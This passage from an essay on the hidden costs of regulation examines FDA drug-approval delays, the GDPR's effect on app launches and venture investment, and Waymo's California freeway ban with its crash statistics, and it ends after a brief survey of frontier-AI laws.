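| Total | −$250 to −$350 million |

The net loss was comparable to a tax of 5% to 10% on prescriptions. Peltzman also compared the harm from an occasional drug like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances, and suspected that Americans would be better off accepting more risk. Seidman calls this part highly speculative, since nobody knew how often either would happen.

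The test for waste depends on doctors learning from experience, and Seidman explains why they may not. A doctor chooses the drug but neither pays for it nor takes it, and most patients' illnesses vary too much for him to tell what the drug did. If he prescribes a useless pill for colds, his patients will recover anyway and he will prescribe it again. Sales will not fall, and Peltzman's method will count the pill as a good drug. Peltzman replied that a real advance should at least sell better than the average drug. That is reasonable, but a drug can sell well without being an advance.

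The FDA made a different objection, that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman answered that choosing which drugs counted as important was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant change.

### "Name one"

At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson told Peltzman to "name one, just one significant drug entity" that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman would not name one, and Nelson told him that he had no case. Peltzman was not a pharmacologist, and his estimate depended as much on drugs never developed as on those available abroad. Nelson was in effect asking him to identify an unseen loss, like the sale that Bastiat's shoemaker never made. Apps that a privacy law deters and AI systems that a safety rule holds back are hard to identify for the same reason.

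William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors in both countries. He identified many useful drugs available in Britain that Americans could not get, and found that the extra side effects in Britain had done little harm. He wanted to keep a regulator but have it release more drugs early and then monitor how they performed.

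Wardell's evidence influenced the FDA more than Peltzman's did. One senior official told Seidman that an economic analysis was "kind of ridiculous" but that Wardell's work was important. The FDA approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, which some of its staff blamed on one sceptical colleague who could block them. Its managers began to remove such bottlenecks in 1970, and in 1974 Wardell told Congress that the agency had improved markedly.

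Naming a drug is more persuasive than giving an estimate, but it can also mislead. Peltzman's examples at the hearing included practolol, a British heart drug that some asthma patients could take when they could not tolerate the American alternative. In the mid-1970s, its manufacturer withdrew it from general use because it had damaged patients' eyes and caused other serious injuries. If a senator had successfully pushed for its approval in 1973, American patients would have been exposed to the same risks.

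Politicians seldom made such demands. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that he could find no congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings to criticise approvals had been too frequent to count. Officials who wanted to avoid criticism therefore had good reason to delay approvals.

### Faster reviews and Vioxx

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more staff. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that the average approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the fee laws, mostly in the first five years.

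This change shortened the time officials took to review a company's evidence but did not reduce the evidence companies had to collect. It should therefore have helped patients without much extra danger, unless hurried officials missed problems. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and two co-authors estimated in 2008 that patients and companies had gained $14 billion to $31 billion, with little loss of safety.

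The number of deaths from one drug, Vioxx, could reverse that conclusion. Merck introduced Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. Philipson and his co-authors counted 1,349 deaths, using reports that doctors, companies and patients had sent to the FDA. Such reports miss many cases. David Graham and colleagues compared the medical records of Californians who took Vioxx with those of people who took similar painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationwide, 44% of them fatal, which implies about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths.

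Even the lower figure amounts to a loss of $32 billion if a year of life is worth $100,000, the lower of the two values Philipson and his co-authors used. That is more than their highest estimate of the gain from faster reviews.

An FDA official objected that these deaths were the product of a mathematical model and not real. Any estimate of the deaths caused by delay also comes from a model, and that is not a reason to ignore either kind of estimate. A better objection is that the FDA might have approved Vioxx under the slower system too, in which case the 1992 law did not cause the deaths.

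Vioxx also shows that the victims of a bad drug can be hard to identify. Thalidomide caused an injury so unusual that doctors could trace it to the drug. But a heart attack in an elderly patient with arthritis looks like any other heart attack, so neither the family nor the doctor can tell whether the drug caused it. Graham needed a comparison group to detect this harm, just as Wardell needed a comparison with Britain to detect the harm from delay.

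The effect of delay is easier to see with generic drugs, the copies that other companies can sell after a patent expires, because doctors already know that the medicine works. In 2015 the FDA took a median of 42 months to approve one. Delay kept prices high, because a generic sold for 6% less than the branded drug when it was the only copy and 48% less when there were two. Mulligan reports that the FDA approved 54 generics a month in the two years before May 2017 and 73 a month in the next two years, after a new commissioner made competition a priority. Retail drug prices, adjusted for inflation, rose 3.7% in the first period and fell 1.5% in the second, although a drop in enrolment in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans, may explain part of the change. Cheaper generics also reduce the reward for inventing drugs, but Mulligan estimates that consumers gained more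 than they lost.

### A rule for balancing the two errors

The FDA has to decide how much evidence to demand before approving a new drug. A useless drug sometimes does well in a trial by luck. Under the usual standard of proof, 2.5% of useless drugs would pass. A stricter standard would pass fewer of them but would also fail more good drugs. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) proposes choosing the standard for each disease that minimises the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones.

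Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in an earlier version with the same title, explain the calculation in detail. If we leave out harm during the trial itself, the expected harm per patient is

harm = (1 − *p*) × *α* × *c*₁ + *p* × *β* × *c*₂

Here *p* is the chance that the drug works, *α* is the chance that a useless drug passes, and *β* is the chance that a good drug fails. The harm from taking a useless drug with side effects is *c*₁, and the harm from going without a good drug is *c*₂.

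The economists measured both harms on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), using American data on disease and disability from 2010. They set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug. For *c*₂ they used the severity of the disease with existing treatments, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. They assumed that half of all drugs in trials work.

Suppose companies test 200 drugs for pancreatic cancer, of which 100 work and 100 are useless. In each trial, 1,027 patients take the drug and 1,027 do not. The table compares the usual standard with the one the 2015 paper recommends.

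| | Standard of 2.5% | Standard of 27.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved | 2.5 | 27.9 |
| Good drugs rejected | 19.1 | 1.2 |
| Harm from useless drugs (number × 0.07) | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Harm from missing good drugs (number × 0.71) | 13.6 | 0.9 |
| Total harm | 13.8 | 2.8 |

The looser standard lets through eleven times as many useless drugs, yet total harm falls by about 80%, because missing a good drug harms a dying patient far more than taking a useless one. For milder diseases, the same calculation supports a stricter standard.

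| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Recommended standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 6.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

These are the 2015 figures. In the final version, Isakov and colleagues give ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. They conclude that the FDA's usual standard is too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lenient for some others.

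The principle is sound, but the numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If a drug only just meets the 27.9% standard, its trial result is about ten times more likely to come from a useless drug than from a good one. It still passes because rejecting a good drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, and the calculation assumes the two kinds are equally common. If 60% of the drugs worked, the recommended standard would rise to 51.2%. If only 10% worked and the trial stayed the same size, the standard would fall to between 8% and 9%. A looser standard would also encourage companies to test weaker drugs, which would lower *p*.

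The formula omits effects on both sides. Mulligan points out that patients who cannot get a new medicine often take something else that the FDA does not regulate and nobody has tested, so refusing a drug does not keep them safe. On the other side, a scandal over a bad drug can make people distrust good medicines and can lead, as thalidomide did in 1962, to stricter laws that delay many other drugs.

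### Cancer trials that nobody ran

The formula also applies only when there is a drug to test. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, tried to measure research that companies never started. To win approval for a cancer drug, a company usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes much more time when they would have lived for years anyway. One trial in men with advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while another in men with early prostate cancer took 18.

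A patent lasts 20 years, and a company normally files for it before the trials begin. A long trial therefore uses up most of the period in which the company could sell the drug without competition. Impatient managers may also avoid projects that pay off after they have left.

The pattern of trials from 1973 to 2011 fits this explanation. Almost 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, compared with about 6,000 for cancers that had not spread and about 500 that aimed to prevent cancer. But early cancer might also attract less research because its existing treatments are harder to improve on, or because patients with a good outlook will not pay as much.

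To separate these explanations, Budish and his co-authors looked at blood cancers. For leukaemia, the FDA accepts blood counts and similar measurements as evidence that a drug works, so companies need not wait to see how long patients live. Blood cancers with good survival rates had no shortage of trials, as they would have if poor scientific prospects or weak demand explained the missing trials. Among the deadliest cancers, where trials are short anyway, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials, which suggests that blood cancers are not simply easier to study.

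A second test compared publicly and privately funded trials. Both became rarer as survival improved, but the drop was steeper for private trials. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all had public money. All six drugs the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on either public funding or a measurement that could replace years of waiting.

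Budish and colleagues then estimated how many years of life were lost because of the missing research. Survival had improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers with similar initial survival rates. If survival for those other cancers had improved as much, their five-year survival rates would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, adding about 1.07 years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, the total loss was about 890,000 years of life, or $89 billion if each year is valued at $100,000.

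The 95% confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, so the loss could be less than a tenth of the main estimate. The estimate also includes all the progress that shorter trials would have brought, even progress that a perfectly patient company would have had to wait for. But this is a better answer to Nelson than Peltzman could give, because it identifies a group of patients for whom companies did much less research and a similar group for whom they did more, though it does not name a missing drug.

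It also does not follow that the FDA should demand less proof, because the same loss could justify public funding for long trials, patents that start when a drug goes on sale, or research to find early measurements that reliably predict survival. A long-running, publicly funded study in Framingham, Massachusetts, identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease, and companies could then test heart drugs by whether they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol. No single company would have paid for such a study, since its competitors would have benefited just as much.

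### Proving that a drug works

Philipson now argues that the largest remaining delay comes from proving that drugs work, rather than that they are safe. According to Fox News, his paper estimates that cutting a year from this stage could be worth more than $10 trillion, through earlier treatment and more innovation. Unlike the 1992 reform, cutting that year could mean collecting less evidence, depending on how companies did it.

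Doctors also use that evidence to decide which patients should get a drug. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has little reason to pay for a trial that might show it does not work. Seidman notes that drug companies made broader claims and disclosed fewer dangers in Latin America, where regulation was looser, than in the United States. If approval came before the evidence, doctors would have more drugs to choose from but would know less about each one, and the lost knowledge would be as hard to notice as a missing drug.

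By March 2026 the FDA had published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine the results of a new trial with what researchers knew beforehand. A company with good earlier evidence might need fewer patients. Critics often object that these methods let personal beliefs into the analysis. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a blog post on a commentary written for the medical journal JAMA, replies that the FDA treats the starting point of the analysis as information from before the study. It adds that researchers already use such information to decide how many patients to enrol in conventional trials.

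This information would help to estimate *p* in the formula above, the chance that a drug works, which Isakov and colleagues assumed to be one half. It would not establish how much harm each error does. The guidance was still a draft, so there was no record of approvals to show whether it brings good drugs to patients sooner, or whether companies choose earlier evidence that makes their products look better.

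## European data-protection law: apps and firms that never appeared

Critics of technology rules often name a missing product, as Senator Nelson wanted Peltzman to do for drugs. AEI's *Bastiat and What is Not Seen in Tech Policy* (2025) applies Bastiat's pamphlet to American communications law and argues that the unseen harm there is often "stifled innovation", or products that never emerge because of regulation.

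One of its examples is the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 rule of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that made broadcasters present both sides of controversial issues. Viewers saw the balanced programmes but not those that broadcasters avoided making for fear of triggering the rule. The FCC repealed the doctrine in 1987. AEI also criticises net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. AEI writes that in 2014 the phone company Sprint wanted to sell a cheap plan with unlimited calls, texts and one social media app, but dropped the idea when critics complained that it favoured one service over others.

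Sprint did announce a plan much like this one. Kim (2014) reported in *What Sprint's New Wireless Plan Says About the Future of Mobile* that Sprint's prepaid brand, Virgin Mobile, would charge $11.98 a month for 20 minutes of calls, 20 texts and unlimited use of Facebook, Twitter, Pinterest or Instagram. Some Walmart stores were to sell it from 9 August. The FCC did not regulate net neutrality on wireless networks at the time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Virgin Mobile smartphone plan*. AEI may have another version in mind, but customers had at least heard of this product.

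The Fairness Doctrine is a better example because researchers could see what broadcasters did after it ended. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, looked for a chilling effect in radio. The Cato Institute reports that informational programming grew dramatically after the FCC loosened its controls in 1981 and 1987. But music listeners were also moving from AM to FM radio in those years, which gave AM stations a reason to switch to talk regardless of the rules.

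Even a sound example shows only that a rule stopped something. It doesn't show how many other products the rule stopped, whether customers would have liked them, or what the rule made possible. Without net neutrality, a phone company might have blocked a small start-up, but we can't identify which start-ups, if any, the rule saved. To weigh a rule, we need to count the missing products and estimate their value.

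### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave economists a chance to try both. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began to apply it on 25 May 2018. It covers any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based. An app developer needs a lawful reason to use such data and must often ask for the user's consent, for example before using the data to target advertising. Users can see, correct, delete and transfer their data, and can object to its use. Developers must also build data protection into their products. Regulators can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue, whichever is larger, and by April 2022 they had imposed 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion.

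### Counting the missing apps

For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers about the law in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The answers are direct evidence of missing products, but they leave out developers who had quit the business and apps that nobody built.

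The economists therefore also followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store, checking every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter. Around the time the GDPR took effect, that rose to 600,000. In the year around that date, 1.4 million apps left, about 1.1 million more than usual.

New apps were harder to count. Google publishes no full list, so the economists found them through the store's suggestions of similar apps, often months after launch. An apparent fall in recent launches could have meant only that they had not yet found the latest apps. To avoid this error, they compared apps from different quarters at the same age, and found that launches fell by 47% after the GDPR.

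Users probably lost little from the departures, because the apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage. The missing launches could matter much more, even though most new apps fail. About 5% of new apps reach 100,000 installations within a year, so suppose developers would have launched 1,000 apps, of which 50 would have become popular. If 472 of those apps never launch, how much users lose depends on whether developers can tell in advance which apps will succeed.

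| | Apps launched | Popular apps |
|---|---|---|
| No fall in launches | 1,000 | 50 |
| 47% fall, developers know which apps will succeed | 528 | 50 |
| 47% fall, developers have no idea | 528 | 26 |
| 47% fall, using the estimated fall in popular apps | 528 | 30 |

If developers know in advance which apps will succeed, they give up only those that would have failed, and users lose almost nothing. If they have no idea, the law removes popular and unpopular apps in equal proportion. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so developers seem to know very little about which apps will succeed.

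### From missing apps to lost value

A popular app is no great loss if another does nearly the same thing. To allow for this, the economists used a model in which each person chooses among all the apps on offer or takes none. The model includes a number, *σ*, that measures how easily one app can replace another. At 0 each app's appeal is entirely separate, and at 1 the apps are interchangeable. In a simplified case where all apps are equally good,

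value of the selection to users ≈ constant × *N*^(1 − *σ*)

where *N* is the number of apps. Janßen and colleagues estimated *σ* at 0.36. Cutting *N* to 52.8% of its old level then leaves 0.528^0.64, or about two-thirds, of the value.

Their full calculation randomly removed 47% of the apps available in mid-2017 and repeated this 500 times. On average, users lost 32% of the value they got from the store. This is a long-run forecast for when every app dates from the years of fewer launches, not a loss observed by 2019. The loss is 13% if apps can replace one another more easily, with *σ* at 0.75.

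Removing apps at random also assumes that developers have no idea what will succeed. When the economists assumed instead that developers could predict success slightly, just enough to match the smaller fall in popular apps, the loss shrank to 17.5%. The study's best-known figure is a loss of about a third, but a loss half that size is just as plausible.

### Was it Google?

Ideally, researchers would compare apps under the GDPR with apps it did not affect. Janßen and colleagues looked for such a group among developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers left the store, as did 38% to 50% of apps from the six countries. They conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, but the numbers would be the same if the cause had nothing to do with the law.

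Computer scientists at the University of Oxford (2022) suspect that Google was responsible for the loss of apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed those that developers had not updated. It was also getting better at detecting clones, including copies of paid apps filled with advertising trackers. Users may be better off without such clones.

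The timing favours this explanation for many of the departures. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect, and half a million more had gone by the end of April. Google could remove that many apps in a day, whereas thousands of separate developers were unlikely to withdraw theirs at the same time. Apple's App Store had no comparable drop, shrinking only from 2.03 million to 1.96 million apps between the second and third quarters of 2018. Janßen and colleagues reply that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave as others. But Google was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules, so either the law or Google's removals could explain that difference.

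Google's clean-up is a weaker explanation for the missing launches, because launches on Apple's store, which Google did not control, also fell by about half by late 2018. Some other change could have affected both stores, such as the market filling up after ten years of growth. But the fall in launches is better evidence against the GDPR than the departures are, and the estimate of users' losses depends on it.

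### Venture capital

Investment in new firms seems to offer a better comparison, because investors record where each firm is based. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares European technology start-ups with those in the United States and the rest of the world between 2014 and 2019. After May 2018, European start-ups did worse than the others in both number of deals and money raised. The gap was widest for newer firms, firms that work with data and firms that sell to consumers. This points to the GDPR, since a general European slowdown would not obviously have affected these firms most.

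A 2018 draft of the study found that the number of deals fell by 17.6% and the money per deal by 39.6%, relative to American firms, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. Reports of the published version give a fall of 36%. A relative fall does not necessarily mean that European investment shrank. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* reports that it was roughly flat from 2017 to 2018 while investment elsewhere grew by 50%. If Europe stays at 100 deals while America goes from 100 to 150, Europe falls by a third relative to America. The loss is then growth that did not happen, and its size depends on whether Europe would otherwise have kept up with an American boom.

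The GDPR may also have changed what happened in America. If investors moved deals there from Europe, the gap would overstate Europe's loss. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors became less likely to lead European deals or to fund them alone, which makes this shift plausible. But American start-ups with European customers also had to obey the law, and any harm to them would make the gap understate Europe's loss. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the comparison is better evidence of a loss to Europe than of a loss to the world.

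### The firms behind a website

Most websites rely on outside firms for advertising, visitor statistics and other services, and many of these vendors collect data about visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Vendors that use personal data accounted for most of that increase.

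Suppose a website buys advertising services from one large vendor and four small ones. If it drops two of the small ones, the large vendor's share of the website's business rises from a fifth to a third, even though the vendor has gained no customers. The law may therefore have protected large data companies from smaller rivals, even as it reduced the number of firms that collected each visitor's data.

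This comparison uses the weeks before the law took effect as its baseline. It is stronger evidence than a comparison over several years, because little else is likely to have changed in a single week. But websites that dropped vendors early would make the effect look too small, and websites outside Europe are of limited use as a check because many of them changed too. The fall in vendor use was also temporary, as Janßen and colleagues note, so it is better evidence of how websites reacted to a deadline than of how many vendors the GDPR drove out of business.

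### French firms with 49 employees

Researchers can avoid some of these problems when a rule applies only to some firms. Many French labour regulations apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to look for inventions that firms never made.

A firm with 49 employees might have an idea that would earn it €20,000 a year and require three more workers. If the extra rules cost €30,000 a year, the firm will drop the idea. A firm with 30 employees would go ahead with it. An idea big enough to need 200 more workers might be worth pursuing in either firm.

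The results fit this reasoning. The share of firms that innovate dips among those with just under 50 employees. When demand for their products rises for outside reasons, firms usually innovate more, but those just below the threshold respond less. The regulations reduced improvements to existing technology but not the radical inventions that later patents cite heavily. They also pushed innovation towards machines that replace workers.

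The comparison group is other French firms, mainly those further from the threshold, and the rules can affect them as well. If a firm with 49 employees turns down orders, a rival with 35 may take them and innovate more, which would exaggerate the dip. Owners with little ambition may also be more likely to stop at 49. To estimate the national loss, Aghion and colleagues needed a model of the whole economy. In the working-paper version, they estimated that the regulations reduced innovation by 5.4%, a loss to households equivalent to 2.2% of their consumption.

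We cannot use the French study to estimate how much innovation the GDPR prevented, because the GDPR applies to firms of almost every size and its costs differ from those in the study. But the study does suggest that the kind of missing product matters. Manufacturers can often tell in advance that an improvement will be modest, so regulation mostly removes modest improvements. A similar burden on app developers may also remove a future hit, because they can rarely predict how well an app will do.

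### What did users gain?

A data leak that did not happen is as hard to find as an app that nobody launched. As with the birth defects that Kelsey's caution prevented, the people who were spared do not know it. Comparing the number of recorded leaks before and after 2018 would mislead, because the GDPR made firms report leaks, so the recorded number could rise even if actual leaks fell.

Janßen and colleagues roughly estimated how much users gained from less intrusive apps. The average number of sensitive permissions an app requests, such as access to a user's location or contacts, fell from 1.42 to 1.32. Two earlier studies suggest that each permission costs a user between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. For someone with 45 apps, the fall is then worth between $1.13 and $11.25 a year. Janßen and colleagues put the loss from missing apps at $28.74 per user.

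The loss is larger in this comparison, but it falls from $28.74 to about $16 if developers can predict success slightly. The economists trust their percentages more than their dollar figures, which they say they do not rely on heavily because they could not measure well how users respond to prices.

The gain is equally uncertain. Apps were already becoming less intrusive before 2018, so the law does not account for the whole fall in permissions. But the estimate leaves out other things the law regulates, including the right to delete data, better security and limits on what a firm does with the data it collects. It also leaves out an externality, since an app that reads a user's contacts collects data about people who never installed it.

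The economists looked for evidence that users avoid intrusive apps, but found that people used them slightly more than other apps. This may be because users do not care much about privacy, because useful apps need more data (a map app needs its user's location), or because users do not know what happens to their data after it is collected.

Some of the missing apps may also have been worth less than they cost to make. When anyone can launch an app, some developers spend money mainly to win users from one another, so fewer launches could save developers more than users lose. According to Janßen and colleagues, the store before the GDPR would fit this description only if apps were worth less than 28% of what their model estimates. That seems unlikely, but this judgment depends on the dollar figures the researchers trust least.

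The GDPR has also had visible benefits. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, that Uber drivers have used their right to see the company's data about them to defend their rights as workers. There is fairly good evidence that the GDPR reduced the number of new apps, but only weak evidence that it did more harm than good.

### The EU's proposed changes

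In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the GDPR, cookie rules and several other digital laws. Supporters expect it to save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The package also covers AI rules, and the European Parliament approved changes to those in June 2026.

The changes to data protection have moved more slowly. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that some data would fall outside the GDPR even if somebody could use them to identify a person. The Council rejected this, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Its position would let websites use cookies without consent for some purposes, such as measuring their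 audience, and would clarify when firms may train AI on personal data.

Parliament still has to settle its position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council. The privacy group noyb has analysed more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament, and its *Ranking* (2026) grades them by how well they protect privacy. In mid-November 2026 the changes to the law were still only proposals.

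The €5 billion is a saving in compliance costs, which firms can see in their own accounts. It does not include any new apps or misuse of data that might result. Turki writes that the Commission made its proposal without a full assessment of the likely effects. A study by the European Trade Union Institute has since concluded that the changes would weaken employees' rights over their data, and a worker who cannot get the records may never find out that an employer misused them.

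## Restricting AI: driverless cars and frontier models

Rules on AI can also keep useful products from people. Researchers can estimate what people lose when a government restricts driverless cars, because the cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. The loss is much harder to estimate for AI systems that nobody has built yet, since they have no such record.

### California's freeway ban

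On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a stretch of Highway 101 near San Francisco that road workers had closed for construction, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and now sells rides in more than a dozen American cities. Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and a driver's video of the attempt spread online.

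California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries. It then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its cars kept running on city streets.

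The hazard was easy to see even though nobody was hurt. Waymo has tried to estimate the unseen crashes that human drivers would have had on the same trips.

### Counting crashes that did not happen

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault. The estimate for human drivers is 3.77. Over the whole distance, the difference comes to 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82%.

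The figure for human drivers comes from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Researchers gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy areas have more crashes. They also raised the number of human crashes to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

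The last column below multiplies each city's difference in crash rates by the miles Waymo drove there.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 498 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 128 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 109 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 58 |
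| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 49 |
| Total (with rounding) | 271.3 | 3.77 | 0.67 | 841 |

San Francisco has 30% of the miles and almost 60% of the avoided crashes, so an error in its human crash rate would affect the estimate most. But if the true rate there were half as high, Waymo would still have avoided about 560 crashes, a 76% reduction. Dropping the adjustment for unreported crashes everywhere would leave a little over 500 avoided crashes, a 74% reduction.

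Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It finds that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

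The check isn't fully independent, because the institute had to use mileage that Waymo supplied and crash reports that companies filed with the federal government. But it does show that the result holds when somebody else decides which crashes to count. It doesn't cover other companies' cars. Those companies must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers yet. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers might have had about three over the distance Waymo has driven, and chance could easily make that one or six. Waymo therefore counts crashes that cause either death or serious injury. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. That is encouraging, but a car that avoids most serious injuries could still have a rare fault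 that kills people.

The 841 figure is also correct only if every Waymo mile replaced a mile that a person would have driven. Some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and driverless cars travel empty between rides. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the miles were empty and every passenger would otherwise have driven their own car. People would then have driven 136 million miles and had about 510 injury crashes. Waymo had about 180, so it would have avoided about 330. If the passengers would have taken taxis, which also drive around empty, 841 is closer to the truth.

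Waymo answers the worry about extra traffic by arguing that crashes would increase only if total driving rose by more than 80%. The arithmetic is wrong, though the general point holds. At its present crash rate, Waymo could drive 5.6 miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes rose. If it replaced 1% of human driving, it would reach that limit when total traffic had grown by less than 5%.

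### What the freeway ban costs

None of these figures covers freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. So even in the case with the best data, we can't calculate how many crashes the California ban causes or prevents. A passenger who wanted to take the freeway may now ride in a Waymo on city streets or in a human-driven car on the freeway, and we'd need crash rates for each option.

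The missing data are an argument for caution on freeways, where construction crews work on foot near fast traffic. A driverless car's mistake can also be more dangerous than a careless driver's, because every Waymo car runs much the same software and others can repeat it. Three of them entered the same closure. But Waymo can't gather freeway data while it stays off freeways. The ban would be easier to defend if the state let Waymo return in stages, for example on routes without roadworks.

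The best-known argument against waiting comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The study compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all of the hundreds of scenarios tested for how quickly the cars would spread and improve. In many scenarios, the difference over several decades was more than half a million American lives.

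Driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers save few lives at first. But allowing them early means the gains start sooner, and driving experience helps engineers improve the cars. The main weakness in this argument is the risk of a public backlash. If crashes by these early cars led governments to ban the whole technology, an early start could lead to more deaths.

On city streets, Waymo has already passed RAND's 75% threshold for injury crashes, so the argument for keeping it off those streets until it is nearly perfect is weak. RAND's argument doesn't settle whether Waymo should be allowed on freeways, because it applies only to cars that are already safer than human drivers on the roads they would use.

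### Which AI laws are in force

Frontier models are the most capable general AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. American law has few rules about when companies may build or release them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that Amodei describes as transparency legislation. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that how California carries out its law will affect AI policy in other states and abroad.

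The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. It would be the first such state requirement, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The House version of the bill leaves it out, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would set federal rules, but it was still a bill when Restrepo (2026) described it in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* in July. The White House also has a voluntary accord with leading companies. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, including documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessment.

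The burden of California's law on developers is therefore mostly paperwork. Critics fear that people will miss out on larger benefits, but that would result from rules that delay or block models, or from many states each regulating how businesses use AI.

### The case from unseen costs

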